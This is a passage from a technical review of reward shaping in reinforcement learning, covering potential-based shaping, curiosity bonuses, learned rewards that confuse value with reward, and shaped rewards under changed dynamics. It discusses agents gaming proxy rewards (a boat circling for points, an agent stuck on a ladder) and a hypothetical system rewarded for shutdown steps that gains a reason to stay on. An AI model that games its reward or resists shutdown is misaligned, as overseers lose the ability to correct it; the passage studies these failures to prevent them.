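Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves, so the two cancel in a telescoping sum. If the path goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot influence that term because it does not choose its starting state.

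A loop can still earn shaping reward. If a room has a potential of −10, then waiting in it earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 per step, and an agent that waits there forever collects a discounted total of 1/0.1 = 10. That total equals −Φ(s₀), which is what the agent would collect whatever it did. For example, if the other potentials are zero, an agent that leaves at once also gets 10.

### Why no other added reward is always safe

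Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward is not potential-based, then for some dynamics and some true reward, the best policy for the shaped reward is not a best policy for the true one.

The idea behind the converse is that potential-based shaping adds the same total, −Φ(s₀), whichever path the agent takes to a final state with zero potential. If an added reward does not come from a potential, one can build an environment where two paths from the same state to the end collect different totals. If the true reward favours the path with the smaller total, but by less than the difference, the added reward makes the other path the better one.

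In the two-route building with b = 2, the agent collects 2 in bonuses on the short route and none on the long route. Suppose the designer values arrivals through R2 at 12.5 instead of 10. The long route is then truly worth about 10.1 from S, more than the short route's 9. But the bonus raises the short route's value to 11, so the agent takes the worse route, even though the bonus itself hasn't changed. Closing a door between L and G could also make the same bonus harmful.

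The bonus is not potential-based. Under potential-based shaping, waiting in a room would earn −0.1 times that room's potential. Waiting in S or L earns no added reward, so both rooms would need a potential of zero, and moving between them could not then earn 2.

Only potential-based shaping rewards are safe under all dynamics, but many others are safe under particular dynamics. For example, a bonus below 1 for entering L leaves the best action unchanged in every room of the original building. Bahrpeyma (2026) makes this distinction in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review published in August, because people sometimes misread the converse as a rule that every useful shaping reward must be potential-based. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of one given task, and these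 include more than the potential-based ones.

So a designer who knows the environment and the true reward exactly has more freedom than the theorem suggests, but rarely needs shaping, since they could compute the best policy directly. Partial knowledge may not add much freedom. *Calculus on MDPs* shows that potential-based shaping remains the only additive change that is always safe even when the designer has certain kinds of information about the dynamics.

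### Conditions that designers miss

The guarantee depends on details that are easy to get wrong in code. Suppose L has a potential of 12 and every other room has a potential of 0. The added reward is 10.8 for entering L, −1.2 for each step spent waiting there, and −12 for leaving. The rewards for entering and leaving are much larger in magnitude than the bonus of 3 that ruined the task, but the short route from S is still worth 9, and entering L and staying there forever is worth 0.

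Devlin and Kudenko (2012) point out in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the discount factor in the shaping formula must be the one the agent uses in learning. Suppose the designer omits it and adds a reward of Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Entering L then gives a reward of 12 and waiting there gives 0, so an agent that stays in L gets a return of 12. Going on to the goal gives a return of 12 + 0.9 × (10 − 12) = 10.2, which is lower, so the agent stays in L.

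A similar failure occurs when γ really is 1. The formula is now correct, but the last term of the telescoping sum no longer shrinks. An agent that enters L and waits keeps its 12, while one that goes on to G gives back the 12 and is left with 10. Klassen lists the assumptions that rule this out: there is a final state that yields no further reward, and every policy eventually reaches it with probability 1. The five-room building violates the second assumption because the agent can wait forever.

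Terminal states cause problems even with ordinary discounting. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. The first gives a reward of 100 on entry and has a potential of 10, while the second gives 0 and has a potential of 1,000. From a state with zero potential, the shaped reward is 100 + 10γ for entering the first and 1,000γ for entering the second. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent prefers the second, even though it gives no reward in the original task. Shaping would subtract the 1,000 when the agent left that state, but the episode ends there.

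Ng and colleagues had left the shaping reward undefined in goal states, since the agent takes no actions there. Grześ argues that this does not solve the problem, because the goal's potential also enters the reward for the step *into* the goal. His earlier proposal, setting the shaping reward for that last step to zero, also fails because the states just before the two goals can have unequal potentials, and the agent then keeps the difference. He instead sets the potential to zero wherever a run ends, so that the last step cancels all the shaping reward the agent has received on the way.

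"Wherever a run ends" includes runs cut off by a time limit. Suppose the designer stops every run in the five-room building after two steps. An agent that goes through L to G earns 9. An agent that waits one step in S and then enters L earns 0.9 × 10.8 = 9.72, because the run stops before the agent has to leave L. With Grześ's correction, L has zero potential when the run ends there, so the second agent earns 0. L keeps its potential of 12 in a longer run that passes through it.

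### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potential as training goes on, for example because a program estimates it from the agent's experience. Some researchers believed that the agent could not settle on a policy until the potential had stopped changing. Devlin and Kudenko proved otherwise. The shaping reward must use the potential that each state had when the agent arrived in it:

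F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t and t′ are the arrival times. The plus and minus terms still cancel, so the agent's return changes only by the potential of the first state at the start of the run. Devlin and Kudenko even tested agents with random potentials that never settled, to demonstrate that the guarantee held.

The added reward depends on when the potential is looked up. Suppose the agent enters L when its potential is 12 and receives 10.8, and the designer's program then lowers the potential to 2 while the agent is there. When the agent leaves, the formula still subtracts 12, the potential on arrival. A program that used the current value would subtract only 2, and the agent would gain 10.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 9 just by going from S to L and back.

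Bahrpeyma describes a version of this error that is likely in modern systems, because many algorithms store past steps and train on them again later. If the program recomputes the potential of the arrival state but keeps the old potential of the departure state, the terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the current potential is sound for each version of the potential, but the learner then trains on a series of slightly different problems, and the theorem does not cover how well it learns under those changes.

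Bahrpeyma cautions that if the potential depends on the learner's own value estimates or policy, the guarantee may hold only for a much larger problem whose state includes the learner. It may then not preserve the optimal policies of the original problem. This is the review's own analysis, not an established theorem, but the case is common because the learner's estimates are the most convenient source of a potential.

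### What the theorem leaves open about speed

Shaping is meant to make learning faster, but the theorem guarantees only that the best policies stay the same.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as changing an agent's initial value estimates. Suppose one agent starts with all its estimates at zero and receives shaping rewards, while another receives no shaping rewards but starts with the potential of each state as its estimate for every action there. Given the same experience, both make the same updates. In the two-route example with a potential of 3.33 for L, the first agent receives a reward of 3 for moving to L. The second gets no reward for the move, but it already estimates L at 3.33, so the move looks worth 3 after discounting.

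Sutton and Barto advise putting hints into the initial value estimates and keeping them out of the reward. Potential-based shaping is another way to follow that advice, so experience can correct a bad potential too, but this takes time. If the designer gives a high potential to R1 instead of L, the agent will start out favouring the long route and will have to learn that it is worse.

The equivalence depends on a table with a separate entry for each state and action, and on an agent that compares the values of actions without regard to their absolute size. Devlin and Kudenko show that it also fails when the potential changes during training, because initial estimates cannot reflect later changes.

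Ng and colleagues tested their method on grids where the agent receives a reward of −1 per step and each move goes wrong with some probability. In one grid, the agent has to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal. They built the potential from t, an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal directly. With n flags collected, the potential was −(5 − n − 0.5)t/5. If t is 50, the potential rises from −45 to −35 when the agent collects the first flag, so each flag brings an added reward of 10. The agent cannot collect a flag twice, because the state records which flags it has. Forbes and colleagues report that the agent learned to visit the series of goals faster with shaping.

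These were small grids with well-chosen potentials. There are fewer theoretical results on speed than on safety. Bahrpeyma cites Laud and DeJong (2003), who explain the benefit of shaping by the *reward horizon*, the number of decisions between an action and the next informative reward. When the horizon is short, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the environment rather than the size of the whole environment. The review also cites an experiment by Müller and Kudenko (2025) in which adding the same constant to every potential measurably changed how well shaping worked in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks estimate the values. In theory the constant shouldn't matter, because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. Features of the reward that don't change which policy is best evidently still affect the networks.

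### Rewards for curiosity

Many designers add rewards that encourage an agent to explore rather than to reach a particular goal. These rewards, called *intrinsic motivation*, may be given for visiting unfamiliar states or encountering events the agent failed to predict. They help when the task reward is sparse, but the agent may pursue them instead of the task. In one experiment that Forbes and colleagues describe, researchers put a television showing random images into a simulated maze. An agent rewarded for surprise stopped at the television because it could not predict the images.

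A smaller bonus could avoid the problem, but it would also help the agent less, and this approach has no general guarantee. The original theorem doesn't apply directly because a novelty reward depends on everything the agent has seen before, not just on one step.

Several attempts to extend the theorem ran into difficulties. Forbes and colleagues recount that in 2003 Wiewiora and two co-authors let the potential depend on the action as well as the state. Shaping then lowers the values of different actions by different amounts, which can change their ranking, so the agent must add the potential back when it chooses an action. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any ordinary reward into such a potential, but in 2022 Behboudian and colleagues proved that this method preserves the best choice only for the first action of a run. They suggested reducing the shaping reward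 to zero during training instead, much as Skinner stopped rewarding the pigeon for looking at the ball. This protects the final policy, but the agent spends part of its training without the shaping reward.

Forbes and colleagues propose a different solution, potential-based intrinsic motivation. The agent receives each curiosity reward as it earns it, and the method subtracts the total on the last step of the run, increased to offset the discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 3 on the first step of a two-step run would mean subtracting 3.33 on the second. Their more general method, generalized reward matching, lets the designer spread the subtractions over the run, as long as every reward is fully subtracted by the end and no part of it is subtracted before the agent receives it. In two small test environments, these methods kept the agent from settling on a worse policy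 and in some cases sped up training.

They assume that the reward for a step does not depend on what the agent does afterwards. This excludes most "empowerment" rewards, which the agent receives for keeping its options open.

*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) applies a similar method to subgoals. Its agents follow instructions such as "put the red ball next to the green key" and receive bonuses for completing simpler instructions on the way, such as going to the ball. An agent can earn each kind of bonus only once per run, which prevents it from repeating a subgoal to collect more reward. When it completes the main task, the bonuses are subtracted from its reward. An agent that fails keeps its bonuses, so they must add up to less than the value of completing the main task. Otherwise, the agent would do better to collect them and stop. Agents trained with this method learned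 from less experience than those trained with the alternatives tested.

Taking the bonus back later may also remove some of its benefit. According to Bahrpeyma, potential-style corrections did no better than unshaped exploration on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. A later method by Forbes and colleagues, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping, kept the advantage of curiosity there. It adjusts the bonus only when the agent's own value estimates indicate that the bonus would change which action is best, and then just enough to prevent this. Those estimates are poor early in training, when exploration matters most, so the guarantee covers the policy the agent finally settles on, not its behaviour before then.

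A weaker guarantee may be enough in practice. Bahrpeyma reports a result by Lidayan and colleagues (2025) for potentials that depend on the agent's whole history and can only rise during training, up to some ceiling. One example is a potential that measures how much the agent has learned about a building. Once the potential is close to its ceiling, the agent can gain almost nothing more from it, and from some point in training onward the policy that is best with the bonus is nearly best without it.

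### Adding to a reward and replacing it

All these guarantees compare a problem with a shaping reward to the same problem without it, so they require the task reward to stay in the sum. Bahrpeyma therefore separates adding to the task reward from replacing it, for example with a model that predicts which answers people will prefer, which companies use to train chatbots. When the task reward is replaced, one cannot ask whether the optimal policies are preserved unless somebody has specified how the replacement relates to the original task. The review also separates out methods that redistribute the existing reward over time or score a run against a different goal, and methods that guide the agent without changing its reward.

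Bahrpeyma did not search the literature systematically, and these categories are the review's own, but the distinction is useful because people often use "shaping" for both cases. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. That is a reasonable description of why the game has targets, but OpenAI trained its agent on the score alone, without adding it to a reward for finishing the race. Putting the score into potential form would have stopped the boat from circling, but it would also have given every policy the same return. The agent would then have had no reason to finish unless the researchers had first written a reward for finishing.

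## Rewarding the means as if it were the end

In CoastRunners, a boat that hits a target is usually making its way round the course. The points therefore reflect the value of the boat's position, meaning what that position tends to lead to, but the agent received them as reward. Marklund and colleagues call this mistake the conflation of reward and value, and in their example an agent can tolerate very little of it.

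A proxy reward r̂ conflates the true reward r with the optimal value V* if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

for some positive c, some constant k and some β that is above 0 and at most 1. The number β is the *degree of conflation*. At β = 1 the agent gets the full value of each state as a reward, and as β approaches 0 the proxy approaches the true reward. In the paper the agent runs forever and the designer wants the highest average reward per step, so the scale c and the shift k make no difference to which policy is best.

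### A small error with the worst possible result

In the earlier three-state example, the agent moves around a circuit. The reward is 0 in the common state, −1 at the instrumental goal and a large value M at the terminal goal. In the common state and at the instrumental goal, the agent can stay or move on. An attempt to leave the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε, so an agent trying to leave waits there for 1/ε steps on average. All other moves succeed.

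Suppose M is 17 and ε is 1/30. A circuit takes 32 steps on average and earns 17 − 1 = 16, or 0.5 per step, and no policy does better. Because the agent never stops, its total reward has no limit, so the paper measures a state's value by how far the rewards from there exceed the long-run average. By this measure, the instrumental goal is worth 15 more than the common state, because an agent already there avoids 30 steps of waiting and a step is worth 0.5 on average.

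| State | True reward | Value relative to the common state | Proxy reward at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 15 | 0.6 |
| Terminal goal | 17 | 16.5 | 16.95 |

Under the proxy, a circuit earns 17.55, or about 0.55 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 0.6 per step. The best policy for the proxy is therefore to go to the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest any policy can earn.

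When M is large, the instrumental goal is worth nearly M, so staying there earns about βM per step, while going round the circuit earns about εM. Staying earns more roughly when β exceeds ε. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy optimal for the proxy earns −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough. Their proof requires ε below β/3 and M above 9/β². At β = 0.1 that means M above 900, but the table shows that 17 can be enough.

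They trace the failure to two properties of the environment. Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often. Others have a high value but a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them without limit. The warehouse is similar because reaching the dock ends the run, but the robot can re-enter the doorway indefinitely.

The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same failure in many environments with these two properties, but they leave a general theorem to future work. They also concede that a real proxy will rarely be an exact mixture of reward and value.

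Two of their practical cases are hypothetical. In one, a company trains an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder with a reward learned from choices between therapists' transcripts. Therapists often begin by asking the patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, and then for longer. If the learned reward is positive for each short abstention, and a cured patient stops coming, the AI earns the most reward by prompting short abstentions forever. The company could correct this once it noticed, but the AI might then pursue some other intermediate goal. In the second case, people want a system to shut down, and its reward function rewards steps towards shutdown. The system then has a reason to stay on so that it can keep taking those steps.

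### Conflation in the two-route example

The same thing happens with discounting. Suppose the designer of the five-room building rewards the agent for each step with (1 − β) times the true reward plus β times the optimal value of the room it arrives in. Waiting counts as arriving in the same room again. L has a value of 10, so an agent that waits there forever earns 10β per step, a return of 10β/(1 − 0.9) = 100β. Entering G earns 10(1 − β), because G has a value of 0, and then the episode ends. Waiting is better when

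100β > 10(1 − β), which means β > 1/11.

At β = 0.05, waiting is worth 5 and entering G is worth 9.5, so the agent finishes. At β = 0.1, waiting is worth 10 and entering G is worth only 9, so an agent that starts in S walks to L and stays there. Its true return is 0.

For other discount factors the limit is (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which is 1/101 at γ = 0.99. This limit does not depend on the size of the goal reward. Raising the goal reward can outweigh a fixed checkpoint bonus, but it would not help here because the value of L would rise in proportion.

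The constant k does matter in this building, because the episode can end. If the designer also subtracted 10β from every step's reward, waiting in L would earn nothing, and the agent would enter G for any β below 1/2.

### How learned rewards acquire the fault

Designers often learn a reward function from people's choices because writing one by hand is difficult. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and choose them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that assumes she likes vegetables will cook more of them, when she would rather have a healthier ice cream.

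In the standard method, which Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, people watch pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the one they prefer. An algorithm then looks for a reward function that predicts these choices by the formula

probability of choosing clip 1 = σ(total reward in clip 1 − total reward in clip 2)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference of 0 into 50% and a large positive difference into nearly 100%.

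This formula ignores what happens after the clip ends, but people probably don't. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice between Partial Trajectories*, suggest that a person scores a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, the reward inside the clip plus the value the person assigns to its last state. Suppose somebody who knows the five-room building compares a clip of the agent moving from S to L with one of it moving from S to R1. Neither clip contains any reward, but L is worth 1 more than R1, so under this model the person chooses the first clip about 73% of the time. The standard algorithm can only fit this preference with a difference in reward, so it learns a higher reward for reaching L.

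Marklund and colleagues prove that this process can entirely replace reward with value. They assume that people choose by bootstrapped return and compare single steps from the same starting state. The reward for the starting state cancels, leaving only the values of the two states the agent reaches. If the comparisons link all the states, with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which is conflation with β = 1. In the three-state example with ε = 1/30, the agent then stays at the instrumental goal for any M above about 1.04. With longer clips, the algorithm learns a blend of reward and value.

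### The ladder and the window

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) applied the standard method to nine games, using clips of about 1.7 seconds. The agents first imitated an expert player, then trained on the learned reward. In most runs, a program chose between the clips according to the game's true reward, and in others, human contractors chose.

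The contractors had instructions to judge only the outcome visible in the clip, but they still rewarded the means. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart was sometimes worthwhile. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. They meant this to help, but it produced what the paper calls "reward pits", in which the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

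Ibarz and colleagues took a learned reward function from a successful run, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the learned reward rose during training while the game score collapsed.

Marklund and colleagues describe the agents' behavior in two of these games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to get to a key. The learned reward was high for climbing the ladder, and the agent stayed at the top rung instead of going on to the key. In Private Eye, the agent walked left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to catch him. Sometimes it did jump but missed, which they attribute to a separate error, a reward for almost catching the suspect.

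The ladder has both properties in their account, since the agent can stay on it indefinitely but can complete the level only once. I am cautious about the cause, though.

The frozen reward functions seem to come from runs in which the program labelled the clips, because Ibarz and colleagues picked the best of several runs and had only one run per game with human labels. The program counted only the reward inside each clip, so its labels did not reflect what might happen next. Ibarz and colleagues blame imprecise timing in the learned reward. One label covers 25 steps, and the algorithm may well credit the moments just before a success along with the success itself. If so, a learned reward can favour means over ends even when nobody judges the clips by what they expect to happen next.

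Ibarz and colleagues found persistent failures of this kind only when the reward function was frozen. When labelling continued during training, new labels could lower the reward for an exploit soon after the agent discovered it.

### Why advantage is a safer reward than value

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) reaches a more reassuring conclusion using a different model of how people choose. In this model, people judge a clip by its *regret*, or how much the agent lost by not taking the best actions. An action's regret is its advantage with the sign reversed.

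Suppose an agent gets a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard formula predicts that people will choose each half the time. But the first has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, and most people would surely prefer the first. In 2022, Knox and others found that regret fitted a set of human choices better than total reward did.

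If people choose by regret and the designer uses the standard algorithm, the algorithm learns advantages, and the agent trains on them as if they were rewards. This turns out to be far less harmful than training on values, as the two-route example shows:

| | True reward | Value of the room entered | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from S to L | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Wait in L | 0 | 10 | −1 |
| Move from L to G | 10 | 0 | 0 |
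| Return from S, short route to G | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Return from S, going to L and waiting forever | 0 | 100 | −9 |

With value as the reward, the agent earns 10 for every step in L. With advantage as the reward, it never earns more than 0 for a step and receives a negative reward for each wasted step. Both returns in the last column are 9 lower than the true returns, so the difference between the two policies' returns stays the same.

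When potential-based shaping uses V* as the potential, the shaped reward is the true reward plus γV*(s′) − V*(s), which on average equals the action's advantage. Using V* itself as the reward is the familiar error of rewarding the potential instead of changes in it.

Knox and colleagues prove directly that using advantages as rewards preserves the optimal policies. The highest advantage in every state is 0, so the highest possible return is also 0. A policy achieves this only by always choosing actions with zero advantage, which are the best actions under the true reward. The agent doesn't need to look ahead, so the discount factor makes no difference. The proof assumes that the advantages are correct for the environment, so the result may not hold in a different one.

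Knox and colleagues also use this result to explain an odd feature of how companies have trained chatbots such as ChatGPT. The training treats each reply as a separate task, which amounts to a discount factor of 0, even though the conversation continues. This is hard to justify if the learned numbers are rewards, but correct if they are advantages.

### The constant that the choices leave open

If two clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes both totals equally, so the predicted choice stays the same. The algorithm may therefore learn the advantages plus an arbitrary constant. Knox and colleagues identify this as the main pitfall, because the constant can determine whether the agent gets a higher return by ending an episode or prolonging it. Suppose the algorithm adds 2 to every advantage in the two-route example. Waiting in L now earns 1 per step,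 a return of 10, while entering G earns 2 and ends the episode. A large enough negative constant has the opposite effect, and an agent in a task with several possible endings might choose a bad one to stop sooner.

Their solution is to let clips continue past the end of an episode, with the agent staying in the final state and receiving zero reward. People then compare steps before the end with steps after it, too, which helps determine the constant. In 30 randomly generated grid worlds, this greatly improved the agents that used learned advantages as rewards. It brought the highest learned advantage in each state closer to 0, but not to 0.

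The remaining errors matter most when the agent can return to a state it has left. If some loop has a positive total reward, an undiscounted agent can repeat it forever, so it will avoid finishing. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will finish even when the best policy is to continue. Across 1,080 runs, this distinction predicted well whether training on learned advantages did better or worse than taking the action with the highest learned advantage.

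Knox and colleagues also found that agents learned faster from approximate advantages than from the true reward, as one would hope with a shaped reward. But choosing the action with the highest learned advantage, without further training, worked even better, so treating advantages as rewards wasted computation even when it did no other harm.

Marklund and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that agents do poorly with approximate advantages. Knox and colleagues draw a milder conclusion. They report that with their correction, performance was worse but "not catastrophically so", though they warn designers against relying on this because the bias for or against finishing often remains. They generated all the choices from the regret formula, so the experiments show what happens if people judge by regret but don't test whether people do.

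The two models of human choice differ by one term. Leaving aside discounting and chance, a clip's negative regret is its bootstrapped return minus the value of its first state. Suppose one clip shows the agent waiting in L and another shows it moving from R1 to R2. Neither contains any reward and both end in a room worth 10, so their bootstrapped returns are equal. The second clip has lower regret because the agent made progress. The standard algorithm will learn to reward waiting in L if people judge clips by where the agent ends up, and to penalise it if they judge by progress.

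A 2015 study by Ho and colleagues, cited by Marklund and colleagues, provides some evidence for the second possibility. In the study, people's feedback often reflected the quality of an action rather than its immediate reward. Using that feedback as a reward could still keep an agent in states with no true reward. This may be the problem of the constant again, because a person who praises a good action gives it a positive number, even though the best action has an advantage of 0.

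### Learning reward and value separately

Marklund and Van Roy propose changing the formula to match how they think people choose. The algorithm learns a reward function and a value function together, so that the reward inside a clip plus the value of its last state predicts which clip people choose. The designer then discards the value function and trains the agent on the reward alone. Comparing clips that end in the same state can separate the two functions, because the value cancels and leaves only the difference in reward.

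They prove that this method recovers the person's goals under two axioms:

- Some reward function represents the person's preferences between complete, infinitely long futures, including uncertain ones.
- The person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. They imagine these futures using some fixed policy and dynamics, under which the starting point has no effect on how often each state occurs in the long run.

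The algorithm can work even when the person's beliefs about the environment are wrong. Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so placed a high value on the other corners. The two made different choices, but the algorithm learned the same reward function from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger values slowed learning, and comparing clips that ended in the same state sped it up.

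The method also works for people who judge only by the reward inside the clip, since the algorithm can learn a value of zero everywhere. It works for people who judge by advantage only if their beliefs about the environment are correct. When those beliefs are wrong, the two alternatives that Marklund and Van Roy consider fail too. For example, a person who thinks the robot can walk through the left-hand wall judges walking into it to be good, and the algorithm learns to reward walking into the wall.

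The model also simplifies by assuming that people see everything relevant in a clip and that watching clips does not change their beliefs. The theorem determines the reward function only up to scale and an added constant, and Marklund and Van Roy rescaled and shifted the learned rewards before measuring the error. This ambiguity is harmless for an agent that runs forever, but in the two-route example the designer would still have to fix the constant, for instance by treating G as a room where the agent keeps receiving rewards after it arrives.

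With limited data, the algorithm may also leave some of the value in the reward. Marklund and colleagues doubt that any method will separate value from reward perfectly. In the two-route example, leaving a tenth of the value in the reward would be enough to keep the agent in L forever.

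## What a change of environment does to a shaped reward

In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides, Knox considers an agent on a grid that has to reach a goal square as quickly as possible, with no discounting. The reward is 0 for each step towards the goal and −1 for every other step. An agent that always heads for the goal gets the highest possible return, 0, so the best policies are the ones the designer wants. But the return counts wrong steps rather than time, so the task is to make as few wrong steps as possible. Knox then asks what happens if the goal moves.

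When the goal moves, the effect on the shaped reward depends on how the program decides which steps lead towards the goal. If it uses the goal's current position, it will reward steps towards the new location. But the designer may have filled in a table with one number for each square and direction, and those numbers will still reward steps towards the old location.

Suppose the grid is five squares by five, with no interior walls, and the goal moves from the top right corner to the bottom right. The old table gives 0 for steps up or right and −1 for steps down or left. An agent at the left end of the middle row can reach the new goal for a return of −2, because it has to go down twice. It can also walk to the old goal for a return of 0. Its best choice depends on the rewards for steps in the top right corner, which had no effect in training because every run ended there. If those rewards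 are 0, the agent does best by going to that corner and staying forever. If they are −1, each step it stays there lowers the return, so it does best by taking a shortest path to the new goal.

Knox prefers a reward function that gives −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal. Moving the goal changes only where runs end, and the return is still minus the travel time.

This failure differs from goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, the reward was still for reaching the coin after researchers moved it, but the trained agent did not go for the coin. Here the shaped reward itself no longer matches the task once the environment changes, so more training on it cannot help.

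Other changes alter the dynamics but leave the goal where it is. A new layout changes which moves are possible, and a new body changes what the agent's actions do. A reward function that described only the goal would still be correct after either change. A shaped reward also describes a way of reaching the goal, and that way may no longer work.

### A door that closes

Suppose a builder closes the door between L and G in the five-room building. The true reward is still 10 for entering G, but only the long route remains, so the best true return from S falls from 9 to 8.1.

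The designer had added a bonus b for each arrival in L from S. With b = 2 and the door open, going to the goal was slightly better than shuttling between S and L forever. With the door closed, shuttling is still worth 10.53, but the only way to the goal is worth 8.1, so the best policy under the shaped reward is now to shuttle, which has a true return of 0.

Shuttling is worth b/0.19, so with the door closed it beats the long route when b exceeds 8.1 × 0.19, or about 1.54. With the door open, the threshold was about 2.11. A bonus between these two values passes a test from S in the old layout and fails in the new one. More testing from S in the old layout would not have revealed the fault, because the bonus was harmless only as long as there was something better beyond L.

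A change can also make a bad bonus harmless. Suppose the door is open again, but the agent has a damaged wheel and each attempt to move fails half the time. With b = 3, a healthy agent shuttles forever, but the damaged agent goes to the goal, because that is worth about 10.17 and shuttling only 8.25. The value of shuttling comes from many future bonuses, and the delays reduce it more than they reduce the value of the single reward at the goal. The limit for b rises to about 4.04. A bonus that worked on a slow prototype could therefore fail on a faster robot.

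### The same shaping, stored in two ways

Potential-based shaping can still work after the door closes, depending on how the designer's program computes it. Suppose that before the door closed, the designer used the optimal values as the potential: 9 for S and R1, 10 for L and R2, and 0 for G. One program looks up the potentials of the agent's previous and current rooms. Another stores a table with one number for each room and action, which the designer worked out while the door was open. As the previous section showed, shaping with the optimal values turns the reward into the advantage, so this table contains the old advantages.

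The two programs give identical rewards while the door is open. Once the door is closed, an agent in L can still push at it but stays in L.

| | Computed from the actual step | Stored table of old advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Move from S to L | 0 | 0 |
| Push at the closed door in L | −1 | 0 |
| Move from S to R1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Return from S, long route to G | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Return from S, going to L and pushing forever | −9 | 0 |

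The long route is best under the computed reward, and both returns are 9 lower than the true ones, as the theorem of Ng and colleagues requires. Under the stored table, the best policy is to push at the closed door forever, because the table still has a 0 for that action, which used to lead to G.

Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) explain in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* that shaping preserves the best policy only if the next state in the formula is the one the agent actually reaches. A table of rewards for states and actions has the next state from the old environment built into it. If people judge clips by regret, the standard algorithm learns such a table, which seriously limits the reassuring result about advantages. The table is among the safest proxies while a building stays the same, but once a door closes it becomes one of the worst.

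The computed version has a milder problem. Moving from S to L still gives 0 and moving to R1 gives −0.9, so a new learner will at first prefer L. It then loses 1.9 on the way back to S. The old potential now favors the wrong move, which slows learning but doesn't change the task.

### Rewards that survive a change of dynamics

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from an expert's behaviour. If the expert walks from S through L to G with the door open, the true reward and the table of advantages explain the behaviour equally well, and nothing the expert does in that building can distinguish the two.

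Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the kind of reward one would like to recover instead. They call a reward function *disentangled* if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set. For the set that contains the open and the closed building, the shaped reward computed from actual steps is disentangled, but the stored table is not. The definition doesn't allow for degrees of disentanglement, and they leave a graded version to later work.

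Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning or AIRL, alternates between two kinds of training. A classifier learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent then trains on a reward that is higher the more a step looks like the expert's. In the plainest version, the function inside the classifier ends up equal to the expert's advantages, which is the stored table again. Fu and colleagues therefore give that function the form

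g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where g depends only on the current state s, and s′ is the next state. The terms in h have the form of potential-based shaping, so they can absorb whatever shaping is needed to explain the expert. After training, one keeps g and discards h. Marklund and Van Roy's method treats its value function in the same way.

Fu and colleagues prove that with deterministic dynamics and a true reward that depends only on the state, g is the true reward plus a constant, and h is the optimal value plus a constant. Let r be the true reward and r′ the learned one. If both depend only on the state and both give every action the same advantage in the training environment, they must differ by a shaping term:

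r′(s) − r(s) = γf(s′) − f(s)

for some potential f. The left side is the same whatever the agent does in s, so the right side must be too. All the states that the agent can reach from s in one step must therefore have the same potential. Call two such states linked. If chains of links connect all the states, f is constant everywhere, and the learned reward can differ from the true one only by a constant.

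The five-room building satisfies this condition, but a chessboard on which a robot has to move to a neighbouring square at every step does not. Every move changes the colour of the robot's square, so no link joins the two colours. A bonus of 1 for every step that starts on a white square adds the same total to every policy from a given starting square, so the expert's behaviour cannot reveal whether the bonus is there. If a later version of the robot can stand still, it can stop on a white square and collect the bonus at every step.

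### Why a reward on states is not enough by itself

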